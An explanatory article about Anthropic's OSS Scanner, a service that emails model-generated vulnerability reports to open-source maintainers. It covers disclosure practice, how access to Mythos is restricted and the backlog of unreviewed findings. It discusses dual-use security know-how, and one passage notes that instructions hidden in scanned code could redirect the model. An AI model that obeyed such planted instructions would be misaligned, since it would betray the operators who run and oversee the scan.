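# How OSS Scanner Brings Claude Mythos's Vulnerability Findings to Open-Source Maintainers

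## What OSS Scanner is and why Socket called it a fast track

OSS Scanner is a free service from the AI company Anthropic that searches open-source software for security flaws and emails its findings to the people who maintain the code. Anthropic launched it on 8 October 2026, and projects have to ask to join. The service's models include Claude Mythos, a family of models so good at finding flaws that Anthropic gives only vetted users direct access. No person checks the reports before they go out. A week after the launch, the security company Socket described the service as a fast track to Mythos findings. How well that description fits depends on what normally happens to a security report and which part of the process the service speeds up.

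### Vulnerabilities and the people who fix them

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make it do something its owners never intended. Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found. A flaw in the publishing platform Ghost let anyone without an account read anything in a site's database. Anthropic rates it critical, with a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. A flaw in dnsmasq, a small program that looks up internet addresses for a network, could hang the program in an endless loop. That could be disruptive and perhaps expensive, but an attacker can't use the flaw to read or take anything, and it is rated only medium. Many of the others are memory errors, in which the program reads or writes past the end of the space it set aside. An attacker can exploit such an error with a carefully built file or network message to crash the program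 or, in bad cases, take control of the machine.

eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* describes a more alarming case, a flaw that Mythos Preview, the first of the Mythos models, found in wolfSSL. wolfSSL is a cryptography library, code that other programs use to encrypt their connections, and it runs in billions of devices. The flaw could have let an attacker forge certificates, the digital documents an app uses to check that it is connected to the real bank, so a fake banking site could have passed as the real one. wolfSSL has since patched it.

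Like the other programs here, wolfSSL is open source, so anyone may read the code and build on it. Anthropic (2026) describes open source as "the free, shared code that most software depends on". Companies put libraries like wolfSSL into their products instead of writing their own, and those libraries in turn use other libraries. This saves a great deal of work, but it also means that a mistake in wolfSSL affects every device that carries it. The mistake is best fixed in the original project, after which every product still has to adopt the new version.

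Maintainers decide what goes into an open-source project and handle its bug reports. Some large projects, such as OpenSSL, have an organisation behind them, but most have much less support. Ulises Gascon, a security engineer for the Node.js project, wrote Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* for maintainers who have never dealt with a security report. Alpha-Omega is a Linux Foundation project that pays for open-source security work. Gascon describes the people who check the reports, write the fixes and ship the releases as mostly unpaid volunteers. He says that in most projects, a private security report reaches exactly one person.

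### What normally happens to a report

If a researcher posts a flaw online, attackers learn of it on the same day as the maintainer. The usual practice is therefore coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder tells the maintainer privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes the details. eWeek explains that this gives software teams time to verify the flaw and users time to update before the details become public. There is normally a deadline, because without one a maintainer could keep the flaw secret indefinitely without fixing it. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a deadline of 90 days for reports made before 2027 and a considerably shorter one for later reports.

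On GitHub, the website where a great many open-source projects keep their code, the private report turns up in the project's Security tab. Nobody has checked it. The maintainer has to do the triage, which means finding out whether the flaw is real, whether somebody has reported it already, how serious it is and whether it is the project's problem at all. The question of whose problem it is can sink a report that looks convincing. Maintainers of Lodash, a JavaScript library, close around 95% of the reports they receive, Alpha-Omega reports, and many of those come with a proof of concept that runs. A demonstration can work perfectly and show only that the library misbehaves when a programmer feeds it something the project never undertook to handle. This is why some projects write down a threat model, a statement of which inputs and attackers the software is meant to withstand. (The Lodash figure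 covers reports from all comers, so it is no guide to the quality of Anthropic's. It does show that a working test case doesn't finish the maintainer's job.)

If the flaw is real and belongs to the project, the maintainer writes the fix in a private copy of the code so that the change doesn't reveal the flaw publicly. In Gascon's experience, the change is usually small, and the difficulty is in the work surrounding it. For instance, GitHub's automatic tests don't run in the private copy, so the maintainer has to check by hand for problems the tests would have caught.

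The maintainer then publishes the new release and a public notice, which on GitHub is called a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA). Many flaws also get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which anyone can use to look them up. The Ghost flaw is CVE-2026-26980, and a company that runs Ghost can search for that number to learn whether it needs to update. Some maintainers ship a fix without publishing an advisory, as Anthropic notes on its dashboard.

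The number of these records has become a strain. Alpha-Omega expects around 100,000 new CVEs in 2026, which would be the first year to reach that figure. There had been 88,601 by 29 October, more than double the number by the same date in 2025. The OpenJS Foundation, which assigns CVE numbers for a group of JavaScript projects, went from three in all of 2025 to almost 150 by the autumn of 2026.

### What Anthropic launched

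Language models have become very good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test of this skill, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Mythos so they could find flaws in their own software before attackers did. Anthropic also used its models to search important open-source projects. In six months the models produced more than 29,000 candidates, or suspected flaws before human review, and people had managed to review about 6,000 of them.

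Anthropic normally has an outside security firm confirm a finding before the maintainer learns of it, but some maintainers did not want to wait. *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026) reported that some organisations asked for everything the model had found in their software, including unreviewed findings, and that these requests led Anthropic to create OSS Scanner.

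To use OSS Scanner, a core maintainer applies through a public GitHub repository. Anthropic decides case by case, favouring established projects that matter to infrastructure and to users' security. A model scans the code, and the project then receives a bundle of reports by email. Each report explains a suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, when the model has a fix, how to repair it. The maintainer checks the reports and decides what to do about them. Later scans look for flaws introduced by new code and for old ones that earlier scans missed (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

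AI agents do some cross-checking before the email goes out, according to Cornelißen's *OSS Scanner* (2026), which also quotes Anthropic's description of the reports as "fully model-generated, without human review or triage". Cornelißen says the service is modelled on OSS-Fuzz, which Google runs for open-source projects. OSS-Fuzz relies on fuzzers, programs that feed malformed input to software until something breaks. Anthropic uses language models instead, and has adopted much of Google's test for which projects may join.

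The launch was one half of the Anthropic Cyber Mission, a programme to support defenders that the company announced the same day. The other half aims to protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it has eleven founding partners, including CrowdStrike and Hitachi. Axios broke the news with a headline about the infrastructure half, *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026). Anthropic said it was doing more because Glasswing's partners had found many vulnerabilities but "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

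### Socket's description

Socket published *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) on 15 October. The article describes OSS Scanner as a free tool that uses Mythos and other Claude models to find vulnerabilities and sends maintainers reports with proposed fixes.

Gooding probably took the phrase "fast track" in Socket's blog post from Anthropic's web page for the service, *OSS Scanner*, which contains the sentence "OSS Scanner provides an optional fast track." The page is undated, so Anthropic could have borrowed the phrase from Socket, but this is much less likely because Anthropic's launch post had linked to the page a week before Gooding's post. The phrase is best read as Anthropic's description of its own product, which Socket could repeat without measuring the service's speed.

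Gooding's headline names Mythos, while Anthropic's service page says only that "our strongest models" do the scans. The headline is accurate but incomplete. Anthropic's announcement includes Mythos among the models, as Cornelißen also reports, but Gooding's one-line summary mentions "other Claude models" too, so a maintainer shouldn't assume that Mythos wrote a given report.

Socket sells software supply-chain security. A product's software supply chain is all the borrowed code that goes into it, and an attack on it means slipping malicious code into a package that developers download and trust. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Socket's platform blocks such packages before developers download them and also flags known vulnerabilities. In May, Socket's founder announced that the company had raised $60 million in Series C funding at a $1 billion valuation (Aboukhadijeh, 2026).

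Socket also has business ties to the companies it writes about. Its website carries a customer case study on Anthropic, which makes OSS Scanner. It has also announced that it and the security firms Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits are in the first cohort of Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme run by Anthropic's chief rival, OpenAI. These ties are a reason not to treat the headline as an independent endorsement, but they don't suggest that Gooding got anything wrong. Readers can check her summary against Anthropic's own pages.

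### How fast the fast track is

The service speeds up one step, the wait for human review. On the standard route, a security firm has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is and write the report, and there are far more candidate flaws than reviewers. An enrolled project skips that queue and gets its reports "as soon as they’re scanned", in Anthropic's words. Enrolment is optional, so projects that don't enrol stay on the standard route, and those that do can return to it.

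The scans have no fixed schedule. Pogorelec reports that their frequency will depend on demand and on how widely people use the project. The steps after the email don't automatically get faster either. The maintainer now does the checking that the security firm would have done, with the help of a reproducer (a self-contained test that triggers the flaw) and perhaps a draft patch. This may well suit a team with time to spare, but for one that is already behind, the fast track could lead to a slower fix. Anthropic more or less concedes this when it says the service is for projects already keeping up with verified reports of serious flaws.

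"We can’t guarantee the scanner will be perfect," Anthropic wrote in a passage Pogorelec quotes. The company acknowledged that reports can overstate a flaw's severity or get a project's security assumptions wrong. Professional testers found very few outright false alarms in an early sample of serious findings. But a report can describe a genuine bug and still be wrong about how much it matters, which leaves the maintainer to dispute the assessment.

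By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities to maintainers, with and without outside review, and knew of patches for 629. That gap will narrow, since patches take time and many of the reports were recent. But reporting a flaw quickly doesn't guarantee a quick fix. An unreviewed report from OSS Scanner doesn't start the 90-day clock, so the maintainer has no deadline unless Anthropic later validates the finding.

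## How findings can be shared while the model stays restricted

A maintainer who joins OSS Scanner receives what Mythos found in the project's code but can't use Mythos through the service. Anthropic set it up this way because it thinks the model would be very dangerous in the wrong hands and its findings much less so. There is good evidence that the model is dangerous, but whether its findings are safe to share depends on what they contain and who reads them.

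### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because a model that finds flaws can help people break into code as well as fix it. In its launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". It expected these abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would use them carelessly, and wanted defenders to have a head start.

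Anthropic backed this up with examples of flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use it to crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. In the video software FFmpeg, the model found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. It also found several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, and combined them to let someone with an ordinary account take complete control of a machine. Maintainers have since patched all of these flaws. The Linux result is the most worrying for anyone deciding who should have the model, because Mythos also worked out how to use the flaws in an attack.

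The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare saw something similar when it tried Mythos Preview on its own systems. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* describes how the model linked several minor bugs into one serious attack. Other leading models found some of the same bugs but failed to turn them into working exploits (code that uses a flaw to do harm).

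Anthropic also cites the steep rise in scores on CyberGym since the start of 2025. In *CyberGym*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,507 old flaws from 188 open-source projects. In the main task, the model gets the code from before the fix and a short description of the flaw, including its rough location and cause. It must then write an input that triggers the flaw. The attempt counts only if the input crashes the unfixed program but not the fixed one. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that security experts need about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report.

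Anthropic somewhat loosely describes the rise in scores as models "finding" more vulnerabilities. CyberGym's main task gives the model a description of the flaw, so it measures how well a model can reproduce a flaw more than how well it can discover one. CyberGym also has a harder setting without the description. In a separate trial of open-ended search, Wang and colleagues ran 2025 models on 431 projects and found 25 new flaws. CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, so it doesn't measure how well a model can find a flaw like the one in Ghost. The long-hidden flaws in OpenBSD and FFmpeg are better evidence of discovery.

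Quartz reported that Mythos can write a working exploit on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases. This widely repeated figure probably comes from CyberGym, since Tech Jack Solutions' *What Is Claude Mythos?* gives the model's score on that test as 83.1%. If so, Quartz overstated the result, because crashing a program is usually much easier than taking control of it.

Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model in April, scored 66.6%, a significant but not enormous gap. Cloudflare's experience suggests that Mythos was further ahead at turning flaws into attacks. If so, Anthropic most needed to withhold the ability to exploit flaws, and it could share findings without giving all of that ability away.

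### Who has had access since April

Project Glasswing began with eleven outside partners (including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation) and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use Mythos Preview on their own code and on open-source code.

At first, partners had to keep what they found inside the programme. Quartz reported that they had asked for this confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and becoming targets for attackers. Taken literally, the rule barred a bank that found a flaw in a popular library from telling the library's maintainers or warning a smaller bank that used the same library. The rule seems to have been looser in practice, since Quartz had already reported that findings were reaching community and regional banks outside the programme.

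In May Anthropic changed its terms to let Glasswing partners share findings, tools and code with regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public, as long as they allow time for a fix and hold back details that would help attackers. Congressman Josh Gottheimer had written to Anthropic's chief executive that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. His letter probably didn't cause the change, because Anthropic seems to have started telling partners about the new terms the week before. A maintainer could now hear about a Mythos finding from a partner as well as from Anthropic.

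On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the company couldn't yet open Mythos to everyone because that would require very strong safeguards against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built.

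Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview over the summer. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards that block dual-use cyber work, which could help attackers as well as defenders. The US government then suspended all access to both models with an export control directive. Red Hot Cyber reported that access to Mythos 5 returned gradually, including to defenders in critical sectors such as energy and healthcare.

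On 21 August, Anthropic began to offer Mythos's results to people without access to the model. The announcement, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), covered two kinds of product. Security companies would build Mythos 5 into the tools they already sell, and Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner for business customers, would run its scans on Mythos 5.

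Claude Security resembles OSS Scanner, but the customer controls it. A company on the Claude Enterprise plan chooses which of its repositories to scan, can schedule regular scans, and pays for the usage. Each finding includes the type of weakness, confidence and severity ratings, and a suggested fix that a person has to approve. The customer works on the fix in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which runs on whatever models the company already has, so paying for a Mythos scan doesn't give the customer access to Mythos itself. With OSS Scanner, Anthropic selects the projects, pays for the scans, decides when to run them, and emails the results.

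In its August announcement, Anthropic also promised to extend the Cyber Verification Program, which until then had given vetted security workers looser safeguards on its less powerful models. It did so on 6 October, two days before it launched OSS Scanner. All three tiers now include Mythos, and Glasswing's members are moving into the highest one. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the current rules. As of 2 December, approved users could choose Mythos 5.1 or the newer Mythos 5.2.

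An open-source maintainer can apply to use Mythos directly. Individuals qualify for the lowest tier, Defense Access, which covers defensive work such as checking whether a reported flaw is real. They need a paid Claude plan and government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Only organisations can apply for the tiers that allow exploit development. As of December 2026, OSS Scanner is therefore no longer a maintainer's only way to get Mythos to look at a project, but it's free and takes much less effort than applying for direct access.

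Anthropic has been slower to allow products built on Mythos. According to an October version of the same page, it was not yet taking applications from companies that wanted to sell such products through the programme. It now accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. It still excludes products that let customers prompt Mythos themselves.

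| Route to Mythos | Who can use it | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|
| OSS Scanner | Maintainers of established open-source projects | Whether the project takes part |
| Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers | Which code to scan, and when |
| Partner products | Customers of approved security companies | A task the product's maker has fixed in advance |
| Defense Access | Verified individuals and organisations | The model, for defensive work |
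| Red Team Access | Organisations that test security by attacking systems with permission | The model, including for writing exploits |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical infrastructure, and Glasswing members | The model, including for the riskiest techniques |

### The argument for sharing only the output

Anthropic's August post explains the reasoning behind the top half of that table. Anthropic argues that direct access to the model is the riskiest arrangement, because a malicious user can try to steer it towards something harmful. A product can remove that opportunity by running the model in the background on tasks its maker chose in advance and giving the customer only the intended output. Anthropic's example is a repair tool that returns a list of suggested patches. Mythos writes the patches, but the customer has nowhere to type a request for an exploit. Anthropic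 and its partners also check that the model stays within its task. The company concludes that it can let many more people benefit from Mythos through such products than it would trust with direct access.

OSS Scanner restricts access to the model more than Claude Security does, since the maintainer doesn't start the scan. The maintainer controls the code that Mythos reads, and could in principle hide instructions in it to redirect the model. But that would be clumsier than talking to the model directly, and anyone looking through the public repository might notice.

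The argument deals well with the danger that somebody will steer the model, but the model's output can also be dangerous. Anthropic's examples of output, patches and security alerts, favor the argument because they are mostly useful to defenders. OSS Scanner's reports, however, describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet and explain how to trigger them.

### What a report gives an attacker

How much harm a leaked report could do depends on the flaw. For the dnsmasq flaw that hangs the program and for the OpenBSD crash, a reproducer that works over the network is more or less the whole attack. For the Ghost flaw, a test proves that a stranger can read the database by reading some of it. Reproducers for many memory errors are less immediately useful to an attacker. They may only crash the program, and an attacker who wants to take it over still has to write the exploit. Other models fell behind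 Mythos at that step in Cloudflare's tests.

If Anthropic left out the reproducer, the maintainer's job would be harder and the report would not be much safer. CyberGym's main task is to write a working reproducer from the source code and a description of the flaw, and the best models now succeed more than 85% of the time. Because open-source code is public, anyone who got hold of the description could probably have a model write the reproducer, at least for the memory errors that CyberGym covers.

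These reports can also stay dangerous for a long time. By early November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had disclosed through all its routes. Some projects may have fixed flaws without Anthropic noticing, but maintainers' inboxes and issue trackers presumably still hold thousands of reports of unpatched flaws. Wang and colleagues note that attackers also routinely study public patches to work out what was wrong, then target people who haven't updated. They included a version of the CyberGym task that tests whether models can do this.

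The safety of OSS Scanner depends heavily on who receives the reports, and Anthropic checks that applicants are core maintainers of the project. A dishonest maintainer is probably the lesser worry. Someone who can already put code into every copy of a library doesn't gain much from learning about a bug in it, although exploiting an existing bug is easier to deny than planting a backdoor. It would be worse if an impostor enrolled or an attacker broke into a real maintainer's email account, and restricting access to Mythos doesn't prevent either.

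The restriction does limit the damage. A stolen OSS Scanner report exposes certain flaws in one project, while a stolen login for the model would let someone search any code they liked until Anthropic noticed. For most projects, a stolen report is therefore far less dangerous than access to Mythos, but one serious flaw in a library as widely used as wolfSSL could do enormous harm.

Claude Security has a related problem. Anthropic says customers use it to scan code they own, but anyone can copy an open-source library into a private repository, and most companies have good reasons to do so. Anthropic's August post doesn't explain how the company would spot a customer scanning someone else's library for flaws to attack. OSS Scanner avoids this problem by sending a project's findings to the people who run it.

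### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI has mostly preferred to give vetted people the model itself. It announced its programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) in February, and by April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, when only about 40 organisations were getting Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). The programme, now called Daybreak, has a Blue tier that loosens the safeguards on some general models and a Red tier that adds models OpenAI trained for security work. On OpenAI's own set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits, GPT-5.6-Cyber complied 95.0% of the time and the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%, according to *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). OpenAI relies on identity checks, monitoring and legal promises to keep attackers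 out. Unlike a maintainer reading an OSS Scanner report, a defender with the model can ask follow-up questions and try things that no product designer thought of. But if OpenAI approves the wrong person, that person gets the model too. The two companies have since moved closer together. OpenAI started letting security vendors put its model into their own products in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026), and in November it limited its newest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small number of approved customers at first (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). Anthropic now lets verified individuals prompt Mythos.

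### When comparable models are widely available

In June Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Six months have passed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September despite warning about the model's hacking ability (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, doesn't require security vetting either, and OpenAI applies its standard safeguards to users it hasn't approved.

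Anthropic's own public model, Fable 5.1, may be the closest match to Mythos. *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, a blog post by Liu, describes Mythos 5.1 as identical to Fable 5.1 except for more permissive safeguards for vetted users. If that's right, the public already has access to the underlying model, and Anthropic is restricting what people may do with it. A determined attacker might get around those safeguards, and a rival could release a similar model without them.

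If either happens, restricting access to Mythos will protect much less than it did in April, because attackers will be able to scan wolfSSL themselves. A leaked OSS Scanner report will also matter less, since it will contain little that an attacker couldn't get by paying for a scan. Holding a report back will be riskier than sending it, because an attacker may find the flaw before the maintainer hears about it. This is a strong reason to send reports sooner, even unreviewed ones, to maintainers who have time to deal with them.

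## The reviewed route for Mythos findings and its backlog

Anthropic began searching open-source projects with an early version of Mythos Preview in February 2026, eight months before it launched OSS Scanner. It planned for outside security experts to check each finding before it went to maintainers. Projects that don't enrol in OSS Scanner still depend on this reviewed route, which spares them many false alarms but is slow. By 2 November the experts had reviewed about one in six of the possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged, and fewer than a third of those they confirmed had gone to maintainers through this route.

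### From candidate to report

A finding starts as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or "vulnerability hypothesis" that Claude produces. Anthropic counts both the same way. A crash is good evidence of a bug, though an attacker may be unable to exploit it. A hypothesis can be much weaker, since the model may only have read the code and flagged something that looked wrong.

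Anthropic uses six outside security firms to check the candidates and prioritizes those that appear critical or high in severity. Anthropic explained in May that the reviewers reproduce and rate each flaw and look for an existing fix before they write to the maintainer. Anthropic's own staff reviewed a small number of cases.

All this takes skilled people a lot of time. To reproduce a flaw, a reviewer may have to build the right version of an unfamiliar program and set it up the way its users do. Severity can be harder to determine, because it depends partly on facts outside the code. For instance, some projects have their own rules for what counts as critical, and Claude doesn't have those rules when it makes its first assessment.

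If the flaw is real, the firm writes a report for the maintainer. Anthropic promises to label reports that began with an AI finding and to include a suggested fix when it has one, marked with its source. It also offers to help make the fix ready for the project to ship.

Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project's maintainers before sending them a large number of findings. Flaws that attackers are already using are an exception because they can't wait. By May, several maintainers had told Anthropic that they were severely short of time, and some had asked it to slow down.

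When the 90-day disclosure window closes, Anthropic publishes the name of the project, the type of flaw and usually its own analysis.

### Some findings that came through

One of the most serious published findings is in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses to encrypt traffic. The flaw is a use-after-free, meaning the program keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it, when something else may already be stored there. It affects the code that checks signatures on certain messages, including signed emails. An attacker who sends a specially crafted message could corrupt the program's memory and perhaps run their own code.

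SecurityWeek reported that OpenSSL fixed the flaw in releases that patched 18 vulnerabilities. SecurityWeek credited the discovery to a researcher at Calif, one of the six firms, working with Claude and Anthropic. The published record, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-AYWQW7P2 · openssl/openssl*, contains two alternative fixes but no reproducer, which the maintainers could request by email. It credits the discovery to Claude without naming the model, so it doesn't show whether Mythos found the flaw.

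A flaw in the PostgreSQL database let anyone who could connect to the server trigger unbounded recursion, in which code keeps calling itself until it runs out of memory, without sending a message or entering a password. This would probably crash the server, disrupting the websites and businesses that rely on it. Anthropic lists the flaw as high severity, and it now has a public CVE record and an advisory.

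wolfSSL, the library with the certificate flaw, had many other problems too. In one of them, the program copied a value into a space too small to hold it. Calif confirmed that flaw and rated it high, while Anthropic's dashboard lists it as medium. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-JS5D1Z2X · wolfssl/wolfssl* (2026), the company logged the finding on 16 April and sent it to the maintainer on 28 May, six weeks later. The record also gives 28 May as the date when wolfSSL acknowledged the report and released a patch, and when Anthropic published the details.

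That would be remarkably fast. More likely, wolfSSL knew about the flaw before the formal report, or someone at Anthropic filled in several dates at once. The six weeks are at best a rough estimate of how long the maintainer waited.

Patrick Garrity tracks Anthropic's findings for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he attributes 442 CVEs to Anthropic and finds evidence that attackers have exploited two of them, including the flaw in Ghost that let strangers read a site's database.

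The low number gives some reason to doubt that a typical finding on Anthropic's list is an emergency. Garrity takes it as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but this seems hasty. Attackers exploit only a small share of published flaws, and the purpose of telling maintainers first is to release a fix before anyone attacks. The count also can't include attacks nobody has noticed.

### What the public ledger proves

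Most of the findings are still secret, so outsiders can't read them to check Anthropic's claims. Anthropic partly addresses this with a public ledger covering findings that the company has reported or plans to report. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November.

Each entry begins as a SHA-3-512 hash, a string of 128 letters and digits that a standard procedure computes from a document of any length. The same document always produces the same hash, and changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover a document from its hash or to write a second document with the same hash.

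Anthropic writes up each finding in a fixed format, which includes the project, the location in the code, a description, steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings available at the time, and a separate hash of the file that demonstrates the flaw. At first Anthropic publishes only a hash of the write-up and a date. It adds the status and severity ratings once the maintainer has the report. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and normally releases the write-up, so anyone can compute the write-up's hash and compare it with the one in the ledger.

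If the two match, Anthropic had that exact text when it posted the hash, so it can't have rewritten a vague suspicion as a precise finding after someone else published the flaw. It also can't quietly change its original severity rating. Anthropic says it never removes a hash from the ledger, even if it later withdraws the finding, and anyone with an old copy of the ledger can check this.

The hash doesn't show whether the flaw is real. It is also weaker evidence of timing than it seems, because the "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash. To be sure of the date, an outsider needs a copy of the ledger from that day. Even Anthropic's own times don't prove much for the wolfSSL overflow, because the company committed the hash at 8:10 in the morning and revealed the finding at 11:00. The hash is far more useful for a finding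 that stays sealed for months.

The ledger also leaves out most of the candidates, so the public can't verify Anthropic's count of them. Many of the 7,349 entries it does contain show only a hash, a status and some severity ratings, without identifying the affected project, so VulnCheck overstates the disclosure when it describes the entries as findings that Anthropic has "made public".

Still, the ledger's public dates have made precise criticism possible. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity pointed out in June that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline and were still hidden, and that Anthropic had not substantially updated the ledger in the almost three weeks since launch.

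### The backlog before review

Anthropic updates its totals in batches. The 2 November figures still seem to have been the latest on 30 November, when EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) used them. The last column below is the number of candidates minus the number the firms have reviewed.

| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reviewed | Not reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
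| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,900 | 21,119 |
| 26 August | 26,153 | 5,008 | 21,145 |
| 2 October | 29,439 | 6,123 | 23,316 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 6,376 | 31,590 |

Between the October and November updates, the number of candidates rose by 8,527, while the number of reviewed findings rose by only 253. The unreviewed backlog grew by 8,274, or more than a third. At that rate of 253 reviews a month, the firms would need more than ten years to clear the backlog, even if the models produced no new candidates.

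October was unusually slow, though. Between 22 May and 26 August, the firms reviewed 3,108 findings, or about 32 a day, compared with about eight a day in October. The models added 3,134 candidates over the same period, so the stock hardly changed. If the firms returned to the summer rate and no new candidates arrived, they could clear the stock in a little under three years rather than ten. That is still much too long for a maintainer whose project has a serious flaw.

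It isn't clear why October was so different. OSS Scanner launched that month, and if Anthropic includes the service's findings in the total, the first scans could explain part of the jump in candidates. Anthropic may also have moved people from the old process to the new service. Both explanations are guesses, and the next update should help show whether October was an exception.

The figure of 253 may also understate how much work the firms did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives the August totals as 5,008 reviewed and 4,576 confirmed, which leaves 432 reviewed but not confirmed. By November that number had fallen to 367. New reviews can't lower it, so Anthropic must have changed some earlier verdicts or removed some findings from the count. If it removed findings, the firms reviewed more than 253 in October.

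There are other reasons not to read the 31,590 as a count of dangerous flaws that nobody knows about:

- Many candidates will turn out to be false leads or duplicates. Anthropic removed a large number of duplicates from its totals of reported findings in November, and the unreviewed candidates probably contain many more.
- Maintainers already have some of them. Anthropic had sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without outside review, so if the firms never looked at any of these, about 28,400 candidates were neither reviewed nor sent.
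- The firms take the most serious findings first, so what remains should be less serious on average. It would be a mistake to apply their 94.2% confirmation rate to the whole stock.
- The May total covers only Mythos Preview, while the November one includes other Claude models. Some of the growth since May may come from this wider scope.

In May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates that Mythos Preview rated as high or critical, leaving 4,450 still waiting. They had confirmed that 62.4% of those they assessed were both real and serious. If the rest were similar, there were roughly 2,800 serious flaws that no reviewer had looked at. The firms have since reviewed about 4,500 more findings of all kinds, but the models have also kept finding new ones.

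In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to get through the whole list at its speed so far, which was 1,596 reports in about 60 days. This is close to the estimate from the summer's reviews, but partly by coincidence. Most of the 1,596 reports had not gone through the firms, so Garrity's figure understates how long the reviewed route would take.

His main worry was that somebody else would find the same flaws during the wait, which has already happened. Garrity mentions an OpenSSL flaw that another security group, AISLE, found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. He also found several ledger entries in which the patch came before the report, including one for Temporal, a program that coordinates tasks across many computers. When a friendly researcher finds a flaw first, only the reviewer's time is wasted, but an attacker could find it too and wouldn't tell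 the maintainer.

In November Garrity argued that a jump in the ledger's duplicates, from two to well over a thousand, was what he had warned about. He seems to have misread the label. Anthropic marks an entry as a duplicate when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings. If others already knew about a flaw, the company may mark the entry as withdrawn, but it also uses that label for several other reasons. The ledger therefore can't show how often outsiders found a flaw first.

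### The second delay

A finding that passes review often has to wait again. As of 2 November, the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, of which 1,862 (31%) had reached maintainers through the reviewed route and 4,147 had not.

This second backlog, of confirmed findings not yet reported, has grown quickly. On 22 May, Anthropic's first dashboard showed 1,726 confirmed findings and 467 reports sent through the firms, a gap of 1,259. Anthropic said then that it was trying to disclose 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity flaws as fast as it could. Between May and November, the firms confirmed about 26 findings a day, but fewer than nine a day were reported.

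Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs are still unreported because of "capacity limitations", so a good part of the gap of 4,147 is a real delay. But not all of these findings are waiting to be reported. Anthropic counts a finding as confirmed even if someone else has already reported the flaw, or if the maintainer is unlikely to fix it because it falls outside the project's threat model. Some findings may also have reached maintainers directly.

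When Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, it said its limited capacity to validate findings was the bottleneck. That is true of the first backlog, but the second consists of findings that people have already validated. If Anthropic doubled its number of reviewers, they would confirm flaws faster, and the backlog of unsent reports would also grow faster unless something else changed.

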